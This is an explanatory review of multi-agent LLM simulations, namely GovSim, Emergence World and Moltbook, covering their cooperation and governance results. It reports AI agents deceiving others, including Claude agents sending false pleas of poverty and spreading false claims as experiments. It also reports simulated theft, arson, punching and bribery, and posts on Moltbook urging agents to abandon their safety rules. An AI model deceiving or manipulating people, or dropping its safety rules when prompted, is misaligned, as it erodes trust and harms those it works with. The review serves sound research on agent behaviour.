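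The agents rarely bargained hard. An agent that had caught too much usually avoided the subject and didn't argue for a larger share. In one conversation, an agent proposed lowering the collective limit to 40 tons even though the group's catch of 49 tons was sustainable.

The paper calls communication critical to cooperation. To test this, the researchers ran the same four models without conversation. The cells below show average survival in months, first with conversation and then without.

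| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 4.0 | 9.2 → 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 3.0 |

Preventing the agents from talking shortened survival in five of the twelve combinations and lengthened it in five. Survival fell by about one month on average, which was not statistically significant, but the share of harvest decisions above the sustainable limit rose by an average of about 21 percentage points. Conversation therefore restrained the agents, but whether it saved the resource depended on the model and the scenario. It made a large difference for GPT-4o at the river and Claude 3 Opus on the pasture, while GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake without it.

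### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a group could keep its habits when a newcomer joined. They let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth that had no information about the group's history. Its prompt described an agent that only wanted to make money, did not care if the fish disappeared and was willing to break rules.

All five lake communities still lasted the full year, but the agents' catches became less equal. In one conversation, another agent pointed out that the newcomer had just caught 40 of the group's 80 tons. The newcomer admitted to being too aggressive and offered to discuss "a more balanced strategy". This concession is striking given the newcomer's prompt, and the agreeableness already seen in Smallville may explain it as much as the villagers' arguments do.

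Survival fell from 20% to 0 on the pasture and from 40% to 0 at the river. But the river communities lasted only 3.4 months on average, so at least one must have collapsed before the newcomer arrived. The original four also had a new line in their prompts saying that they cared about their village and its people. The comparison with the ordinary runs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of one greedy member.

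### Newer models and a shrinking lake

Smaller models have since caught up with the best models of 2024. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed the main results at the lake and found that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, did almost as well as GPT-4-turbo. With Japanese instructions, its agents still lasted the full year, but their average catch fell from 119 tons to 86. Silverio et al. sustained the resource with a much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size, and that newer models depended less on an explicit limit in the prompt.

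Some recent models still fail the test. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight small and mid-sized models from 2025 and 2026 in a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a month, from its catch or savings, or it drops out permanently. With conversation but no formal laws, the lake lasted 12 months in 72.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded, and its runs lasted 2.6 months on average.

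A community can also fail even when its lake survives. With Mistral Large 3, the lake survived every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents did. The group never exceeded the sustainable catch, so most of its members starved while the lake stayed full.

Rehm then reduced the lake's capacity during the game, to 65 tons in one version and 56 in another. In both, the lake lasted the full year in only 20% of runs. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini show why success in the standard game may not carry over. In that game, its agents had caught an average of exactly seven tons a month, the minimum stated in their instructions. When the capacity fell to 65 tons, their lake collapsed after eight months in every run. Saving part of the early surplus could have been just enough for all five agents to last the year.

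Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With the standard lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank, laws made no reliable difference. The agents often drafted laws that would remove members to reduce demand, then voted them down.

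The votes depended heavily on how a law was presented. In a controlled replay of one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later month and the preview showed no one being removed. In another test, where the lake was too small for everyone, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes when given a sentence about duty to the community, and in 2.5% when given one about self-interest. Even when agents write and pass their own rules, the experimenter's wording can largely determine which rules they accept.

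Other researchers have changed the resource or the balance of power. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) replaces the resource with energy, and Rehm summarises its finding by saying that agents run down a shared reserve like impatient optimisers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same roles and rights, and studies a shared pool in which one agent may seize everything that is left. The equal rights in GovSim make ten tons each an obvious answer, so the agents have little to negotiate.

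### Negotiated restraint or a familiar problem

Overfishing is a textbook example of a social dilemma, and models usually recognise public-goods experiments. An agent may therefore limit its catch because its model learned in training that restraint is the expected answer.

The agents choose their first month's catch before any of them has spoken, so that catch shows whether they can restrain themselves without conversation. In all three of Curvo and colleagues' runs with GPT-4-turbo, each agent caught 120 tons, the maximum sustainable amount, and never exceeded the limit. This is possible only if each took exactly ten tons every month, including the first. Their initial restraint therefore came from the model's knowledge or its calculation, and conversation can at most have helped to maintain it.

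Agents' performance also changes when the story is different but the arithmetic is the same. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without conversation on Qwen3.5-35B, 50 times per scenario. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the agents preserved the lake for an average of 46.5% of the 12 months, the pasture for 21.3% and the river for 11.7%. These figures should have been much closer if the agents had worked out the general rule and applied it.

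Recognising a famous dilemma does not fully explain the pattern either. Piatti and colleagues based the pasture on Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", the best-known account of the problem, yet most of their successful models did worse there than at the lake. The researchers suggest that the pasture is harder because agents must keep track of both sheep and grass, rather than only fish.

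Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear away. They kept the mathematical structure the same, but eight of the eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three in the fishing version. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from their training data that people share chores on a rota.

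Agents can also succeed without talking, so a lake that lasts all year is not evidence of negotiation. Yuan and colleagues prompted each agent to work out whether the group was competing for the same resource and, if so, to divide it into separate shares. Average survival across the three scenarios rose from 26.5% of the year to 85.2%. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning programs practised on a version of the lake, without using language, until they found a good strategy. The Kant-Q method, which learns a single action for all five agents, brought each of them the full 120 tons.

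The best evidence that conversation changes behaviour comes from mixed populations. When all the agents run on GPT-4o-mini, each takes 20 tons in the first month and the lake is emptied. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent, Luke, among four DeepSeek-V3 agents. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that Luke had caught more than the others, and it proposed a limit of ten tons each. Luke replied that he had taken 20 tons to get ahead and would stick to ten if everyone else did.

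Catching ten tons each is no longer safe at that point, because after a first catch of 60 tons the stock recovers only to 80, and a monthly catch of 50 would then empty the lake in the fourth month. The four DeepSeek agents sometimes cut their own catch further to prevent this, and the group lasted the full year in every run. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with the same partner lasted only 3.7 months on average, perhaps because they returned to ten tons too soon. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, one run in three succeeded. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the group emptied the lake before any agent had a chance to object.

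GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after these conversations, which looks like negotiated restraint, but it may also have been reacting to the depleted lake. A group made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents never reaches a second month, so that group doesn't show how the model responds to a depleted lake when it hears nothing from its partners. Running the mixed group without the chat would show how much of the change came from the conversation.

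## Emergence World: five towns run for fifteen days on different models

GovSim's agents make one decision a month for at most twelve simulated months. In 2026 the New York company Emergence AI built a town where agents act day and night for about two weeks and choose from more than 120 actions, such as hugging a neighbour or setting a building on fire. The paper *Emergence World* names Smallville and Project Sid as forerunners, but neither ran as long.

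The researchers ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of all four models. All five towns had the same map, roles, rules, tools and starting resources.

### How an agent stays alive

Each agent steadily loses energy and dies when it runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency, of which it starts with three. The agents regularly present their achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch and vote on who deserves new credits. The only other ways to get credits are to receive them as a gift or steal them. An honest agent therefore depends on the others' votes or generosity to survive, unlike the agents in Smallville, who could not starve.

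Each agent has three memories. The harness logs events, actions and conversations, and the agent can search this log. The agent also keeps a diary and a list of relationships, where it can give every other agent one of twenty labels, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. The harness adds these relationships to the agent's prompt every turn, with a level of trust and a count of past interactions.

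The software restricts many tools to certain places, regardless of what an agent writes. Agents do research at the library and vote at the town hall. When a proposal wins 70% approval, a system agent called the Town Hall Administrator carries it out by amending the constitution, adding a tool, or creating or removing an agent.

### What the prompts already contain

In Smallville, Isabella could spread her party invitation only through conversation, whereas agents in Emergence World have a calendar and tools for creating events and inviting guests. Their prompt also encourages them to hug, kiss and flirt because these gestures are "more memorable than words". A party or romance in Emergence World would therefore be weaker evidence of emergence than one in Smallville.

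Crime is also partly built into the setup. Agents have a need called influence, which they can satisfy by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, punching others, or intimidating them. The passage describing this need also states that physical violence is criminal. Another passage explains how to steal credits and warns that theft is illegal and risky. The researchers included these tools to create moral dilemmas.

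Each agent also has a role with a long-term goal. Flora, the resource strategist, is told to push for taxes, bounties and penalties. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to trade secrets and "take what you can". Anchor is called a conflict mediator but is told to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontations if necessary. The town's constitution makes voting a duty and silence a violation of that duty.

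These instructions can explain much of what the agents chose to fight about and legislate on, but not why the towns turned out differently, since all five towns had them.

### How the towns ended

Crimes in this table are punches, thefts and arson that succeeded.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 |
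| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 59 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The proposal counts for the last four towns come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, and the crime totals for the single-model towns come from the company's announcement, also titled *Emergence World*. The announcement reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's per-agent counts add up to 237. Even the lower figure seems to include at least one act of intimidation, which the paper's definition of a crime excludes.

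The Grok town died out within four days. Crime alone doesn't explain this, because the Gemini town also had about 46 crimes a day and everyone there survived. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them. The Gemini agents robbed one another and burned down buildings, but they also kept recharging and gave away an average of 1.4 credits per agent per day.

To measure social ties, the researchers counted how many of the 90 possible one-way relationships the agents ever declared. The Gemini agents declared 43, those in the mixed town about 34, the Claude agents about 32, and the GPT-5-mini agents one. Variety followed a different order. The mixed town used 12 of the 20 labels, the Gemini town 9 and the Claude town 5. The researchers also calculated Simpson's index,

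D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of declared relationships with label i. D is 0 if every relationship has the same label and rises as the labels become more varied and more evenly spread. It was 0.81 in the mixed town, 0.68 in the Gemini town and 0.65 in the Claude town.

These figures have the same weakness as Smallville's network density. An agent can call another its best friend without any reply from the other agent, and a label counts even if the agent later changes it. The labels could well affect behaviour, since the prompt includes them at every turn, but nobody ran a town without them to test this.

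### Laws that almost everyone approved

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day and kept legislating to the end. Its agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. (Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, has all 332 in favour, and Gizmodo has the town passing 98% of its proposals; the percentage is the share of votes.)

The role descriptions strongly influenced the subjects of these laws. Flora, whose description says that the economy "should punish inaction", proposed a tax on inaction. Other articles dealt with accountability for wagers, which one of the ten agents has the job of making, and with whether public claims could be tested. The original constitution already demanded proof for any claimed discovery.

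The agreement itself is harder to trace to the prompt, which told agents to weigh each proposal and "not simply vote 'for' everything". The Claude agents still voted for nearly everything, much as Isabella accepted nearly every suggestion for her party. But the voting rules probably made them look more unanimous than they were. The proposer's vote counted automatically, and a proposal passed as soon as six other agents voted for it. The average proposal drew 5.7 recorded votes. Three agents could therefore have had doubts about a law without voting on it.

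Passing a law this way also takes little coordination, because each agent can approve the text without knowing what the others think, and the software does the rest. Carrying out the laws would depend more on coordination, but the researchers counted the new articles without measuring whether agents obeyed them. In Project Sid, by contrast, tax payments showed that agents followed an amended law.

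Voters in the mixed town were much more divided. They cast more votes than the Claude agents, but the paper puts their approval close to 55%, and the researchers call anything below that level gridlock. The disagreement may simply reflect different voting habits among agents on different models, so it doesn't prove that they deliberated better.

### A town that never organised

The GPT-5-mini agents received the same instructions about civic duty but made only two proposals and cast no votes. They published 12 posts, while the Claude agents published 249. All the GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days because they failed to do what survival required.

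The prompt described voting, credits and the danger of death to every agent, but this had almost no effect in this town. That is evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that the prompt alone produces the society.

It's less clear that the failure was social. Only 21% of the tools were used by at least three agents, and only 24% of the buildings were visited by at least three. A model that explores so little may be struggling with a long prompt and a large set of tools, in which case its agents would also have died without other agents around. Running a single GPT-5-mini agent with guaranteed credits would be a good test. If it also forgot to recharge, we could learn little about coordination from the town's collapse.

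### Deals that fell through

Trading votes takes more coordination than approving a law, because one agent has to act first and the other has to remember the promise and keep it. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and offered five bribes, meaning payments for harming or pressuring a third agent.

The researchers checked these offers against the records of votes and credit transfers and found two completed vote trades across the five towns. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome each cast the vote they had promised the other, without payment. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote but returned them, saying that "the Signal is not for sale". No bribe was completed in any town, because the payment never arrived, the other agent did something else, or the money was returned.

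A transcript of the Grok town would therefore give the impression of a busy trade in political favours, although almost no trades took place. The records don't show why. Agents may have forgotten their promises, run out of credits or never meant the offers seriously. They also had little time to build trust, because they all died within four days.

### A welcome for an agent that never came

The most elaborate joint activity in the five towns took place after most of the mixed town's agents had died. The town hall approved a proposal to create a new agent, Lux v1.07, and marked it as implemented. The survivors then spent several days preparing for Lux, adopting a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's historical records. Kade and Lovely, both running on Claude, published a joint letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything. They explained that with four members instead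 of three, the group could still reach agreement if one of them malfunctioned.

Lux never appeared. The software listed the proposal as implemented, but no new agent joined the roster.

The preparations were more like organising a party than voting for a tax, since several agents worked towards one future event over several days and produced documents that fitted together. Kade and Lovely's roles help explain the form of the preparations, as Lovely's job was to preserve the town's history and create rituals. But no role mentioned a newcomer, and the need for one arose from deaths during the run.

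The paper also lists a claim about Lux among the verified cases of misinformation, because no such agent existed. That seems harsh, since the town's official record said the proposal had been carried out, and an agent that mentioned Lux may only have believed the record. Agents can coordinate well around a false entry in a shared record, and their coordination will not reveal the error.

### False pleas of poverty

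The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Claude agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the credit ledger showed that they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

To find deception, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible cases, then checked each flag against the records. In the Gemini town, only five of 16 flags were confirmed. In some of the rejected cases, the classifier had mistaken accurate complaints about thefts and fires for fabrications.

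The comparison between towns is less reliable than the individual cases. One false plea sent to five neighbours counted as five flags, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes. Eleven of those flags came from declared experiments, in which agents spread a false claim to see how the others would react. The Claude town also had ten living agents throughout, so it had many more opportunities to lie than the Grok town.

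The 18 pleas were probably not honest mistakes, because the harness puts each agent's current balance in its prompt every turn. An old memory of being poor might still have misled some of the agents. The prompt also shows a rough bracket for every other resident's credits, so the recipients may have been able to check.

These lies may matter for coordination even if there are few of them. Agents in the town can starve, so sending a credit to a neighbour in trouble is one of the most useful things they can do for one another. Agents that help whoever asks are easy to exploit, and agents that have learned this may stop helping.

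### The same model in different company

The mixed town let the researchers compare how each model behaved alongside other models with how it behaved in a town where every agent ran on that model. The table shows violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town | Agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
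| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |

The researchers use the term normative drift to mean that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They think the law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, while exposure to crime made the Claude agents behave slightly worse. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Deepak Akkil of Emergence AI says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread the same way.

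Grok's rate was much lower in the mixed town, but its roles had changed as well as the models around it. Grok filled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. In the Grok town, the first 90 minutes of violence involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Gemini ran two of those three agents, Anchor and Flora.

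Agents running the same model also behaved very differently. Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three. Whether this came from their roles or from chance early in the run, a comparison based on three agents can change completely depending on which agents are included. The paper also labels the Grok model as non-reasoning in the all-Grok town but doesn't specify the version in the mixed town.

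Retaliation is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require agents to learn any norms. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within a minute. If most of an aggressive agent's neighbours don't hit back, its aggression will lead to far fewer punches. The population would still affect behaviour, but the effect might disappear as soon as the agent met others like itself again.

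The Claude result looks like retaliation too. Kade committed all three violations on the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. If Kade had adopted the town's criminal habits, we would expect other victims as well. Kade's violations were also rare, with three in 4,122 actions. At that rate, we would expect only one or two in the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude town, so finding none there is unsurprising.

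Mixing populations didn't make Claude's conduct uniformly worse. Claude agents sent 18 false pleas in their own town, but the researchers confirmed no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town.

The model matters a great deal. The agent in Kade's role committed no violations in the Claude town but had a violation rate of 3.6% in the Grok town. To show that an agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it, the researchers would have to rotate the roles among the models and run each arrangement many times.

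### What the extra days revealed

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the long time the agents had to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. The researchers' logs only partly support this. The Grok agents were fighting and stealing within hours, and the total number of crimes in the Gemini town rose at a nearly constant rate, as it would if the agents' behaviour had changed little over the run.

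The Claude town is better evidence for the value of long runs. The classifier flagged nothing there in the first nine days, and every false plea came later, so a one-week test would have found no dishonesty. It would also have missed Kade's thefts, which came in the second week.

These late changes count against another of the paper's suggestions, that the first week is enough to predict how a town will end. Two of the five towns were already dead by the end of that week, so their outcomes were settled. In the mixed town, crime climbed steeply until about the eleventh day and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the company's *Emergence World* announcement links the levelling off to the deaths of seven agents, which left fewer agents to commit crimes.

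### One published run per town

The researchers ran each town several times and report that its general character was consistent across runs. However, all the published figures come from one representative run per town, so readers can't tell how much the number of survivors or crimes varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and present the results as illustrations of what the platform can show.

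Emergence World used cheaper versions of most models to keep costs down. GPT-5-mini, Gemini Flash and Grok Fast are small or fast variants, while Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, which may have given Claude an advantage. All four are now well behind the best models, so the results are a poor guide to how a town of current agents would fare.

Emergence AI designed the platform, ran the towns and chose which runs to publish. It concludes that autonomous agents need "formally verified safety architectures", which, as Gizmodo points out, the company offers. This doesn't make the logs wrong, and the paper discloses its classifier's errors, but some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, the table of violations lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, while an account of the same run lists 56. The company has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check such discrepancies.

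Adam Binksmith, co-founder of the British non-profit AI Digest, told Shaastra that agents' long-term behaviour needs deeper study now that people hand them whole tasks. He was speaking about his project AI Village, where agents on different models have worked together for more than a year. He compares it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might visit, and doesn't present it as a controlled experiment. Emergence World is closer to one because its towns have identical starting conditions and a complete log, but it lacks the repeated, published runs needed to distinguish a town's typical behaviour from chance.

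## Moltbook: a social network for agents

Moltbook is an internet forum that opened in late January 2026. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Its members are personal agents that thousands of people set up separately, whereas one company wrote the roles, rules and tools for every agent in Emergence World.

According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the site in a few days with help from his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg. Five days after he started, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents.

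### How an agent takes part

The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on its owner's computer and carries out tasks such as answering messages or arranging a meeting. Owners shape their agents through text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on the site, names SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md as the main ones. SOUL.md covers the agent's personality and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md covers its routine, and MEMORY.md covers what it carries over from one session to the next.

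Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent joins when its owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. The file tells the agent to add the site to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The checklist at first asked for a visit every four hours, then every 30 minutes from 5 February. Moltbook's operators can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file.

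### What drew attention

Within days, agents were debating whether they were conscious, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently inventing a private language. One announced a "Church of Molt" with 63 vacant seats for prophets. Its religion, Crustafarianism, soon had five tenets, a lobster god and a theology that likened consciousness to moulting. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Moltbook looked like a much larger version of Smallville in which no researchers had planted the ideas.

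The security firm Wiz soon found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. As Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the news site 404 Media found that the flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

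Most registered agents never took part. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented during the first eight months, about 12% of the claimed total.

### Plenty of talk, few replies

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents that produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. A keyword search found almost 100,000 mentions of governance and about as many of the economy. The researchers conclude that the agents developed governance, economies and religion within three to five days, but keywords show only that agents wrote about these things. A post proposing a constitution counts even if no other agent reads it, and the main community for the Crustafarian religion had just 51 subscribers.

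The researchers also measured reciprocity, the share of contacts that the other side returns:

r = 2M / L

L is the number of links, where a link from one agent to another means that the first has commented on the second's posts at least once. M is the number of pairs with links in both directions. Suppose Ruth's agent comments on posts by Paul's agent and Clara's agent, but only Paul's agent comments on hers. There are three links and one mutual pair, so reciprocity is two thirds.

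Zhang and colleagues found a reciprocity of 4.1% across 148,273 links on Moltbook. Li reports 1.09%. Zerhoudi and colleagues, with 40 days of data, report 3.3%, which they compare with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. The Twitter figure is for follows, which take less effort to return than comments.

Missing data can also lower the measured reciprocity. If researchers record each link with probability p, they record both links in a mutual pair with probability p², so the measured reciprocity is p times the true value. However, they would have to miss more than four fifths of all links to reduce 22% to 4.1%.

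One comment in each direction is enough to make a pair mutual, so a mutual pair isn't necessarily a relationship either. Longer exchanges were rare. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, and only 0.09% were two or more levels below those. The quarter of agents that wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next quarter.

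### Whether feedback and contact change an agent

An agent could still learn from others without replying to them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), from the University of Maryland and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They turned each post into an embedding, as Smallville's retrieval does with memories, and measured how much the meaning of an agent's posts changed over time.

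To study feedback, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

NP stands for net progress, and each Δ is the change in distance from that group of posts. Suppose an agent's posts about software do well and its poems do badly. If its next ten posts are 0.05 closer to the software posts and 0.06 further from the poems, NP is 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real NP values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped the shuffled ones.

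To test whether contact influenced agents, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If it had, the later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post. The average change was again about zero, much the same as for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Among agents with at least ten posts, the most active changed least over time.

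The feedback result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many agents had no feedback to learn from or no instruction to look for it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, and that until about 1 March the checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts.

The contact result is more informative, because an agent that comments on a post has presumably received its text. But the test detects only changes in what an agent posts about. If Ruth's agent remembered Paul's agent and treated it differently the next time they interacted, but kept posting about gardening, the test would not detect the change.

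### Timing as a sign of a human hand

Li tried to separate what agents posted on their own from what their owners prompted. The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at regular intervals, whereas an owner may tell it to post at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average interval between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% came out as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

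Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six viral subjects. Li used an outage as a second test. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that subjects depending on human effort would become rarer afterwards.

| Subject | Timing of the first agent's posts | Times rarer after the outage |
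|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48 |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.22 |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.93 |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.55 |

Li attributes the first four subjects to people. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Yet this phrase declined more after the outage than three of those four subjects did, so a decline after the outage is poor evidence of human involvement.

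The timing measure has problems too, because an agent can wake regularly without posting every time. If it posts at each wake-up with probability q, its CoV will be about √(1 − q), so it has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. If it posts at one in four, its CoV is about 0.87, which falls in the ambiguous range.

The outage also distorts the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours throughout the fourteen-day study, except during a 44-hour outage, would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced. The three subjects whose first posters had irregular timing all appeared before the outage. If those agents posted again afterwards, the gap may have made their timing look irregular.

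An agent's timing can be irregular without human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents as irregular, although their speed shows that they were automated. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. An owner can also direct an agent with regular timing, for example by writing "found a religion" into SOUL.md and letting the agent act on it at each heartbeat.

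Li checks the method mainly by looking at which agents returned first after the outage. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But both figures already appear in an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer days and required only three posts per agent. In the newer version, the overall share is 54.8%, and in one passage Li writes that the heartbeat-driven agents returned first instead.

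The dates are uncertain too. Li's start and end times for the outage are almost 68 hours apart, not 44. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1–2 February, when the site should have been offline according to Li's times. The earlier version also reported that irregular timing was associated with promotional content and disposable owner accounts, but these associations disappeared in the larger data set.

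Li's percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how many agents acted alone, and the method cannot show whether a person or an agent thought of Crustafarianism. The evidence of organised manipulation is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected from the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that a script was posting the comments.

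### The case for a society at the level of the whole site

Norms, shared topics and influence might still form on a site whose members rarely answer one another. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from the site's first days and found six coherent themes: identity and consciousness, tools, markets, community coordination, security, and help for people. The comment network was sparse, with low reciprocity, but had prominent hubs and clustered neighbourhoods. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that differences in activity alone cannot explain the pattern of links. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions.

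The broadest analysis is by De Marzo and colleagues, who studied more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. They found that a few posts and communities attract most of the activity, as on human sites. The rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers argue that agents follow majorities and gravitate towards popular content.

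These regularities are real, but they don't require agents to share norms or know one another. A feed that ranks posts by score can concentrate attention by itself. The researchers also disagree on what popularity means. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's followers and its karma, the site's reputation score, and interprets karma as a sign of trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 in their data, where the agent with the most karma had written only four posts.

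Li, Li and Zhou identified the most influential agents in each day's network and found that the list kept changing. When they posted questions on the site about who was influential, the agents' answers did not converge, and some referred to things that did not exist.

The evidence for shared topics is stronger. The average content of each day's posts stabilised within days and then barely changed. But individual agents were as likely to drift away from that average as towards it, so the stability is probably due more to similar models and instructions than to persuasion. Moltbook's instructions also influenced where agents posted. Every posting example in the archived files used the community "general", which received 63.4% of all posts.

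Zhang and colleagues describe a society that matured from introductions to institutions, because discussion shifted from group identity to governance and economics within a week. But the population grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000 that week, so newcomers may account for much of the change. Their best evidence for norms is that 7.5% of responses to attacks on the site, such as posts urging agents to abandon their safety rules, were warnings or reports. In a larger share, 17%, agents discussed the attack as a philosophical topic.

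### Why relationships stayed thin

One possible reason is that the agents' memory doesn't keep track of individuals. OpenClaw provides a memory file, but an agent may fill it with notes on its owner's errands and never record whom it met on Moltbook. In Emergence World, by contrast, the harness put each agent's relationships into every prompt.

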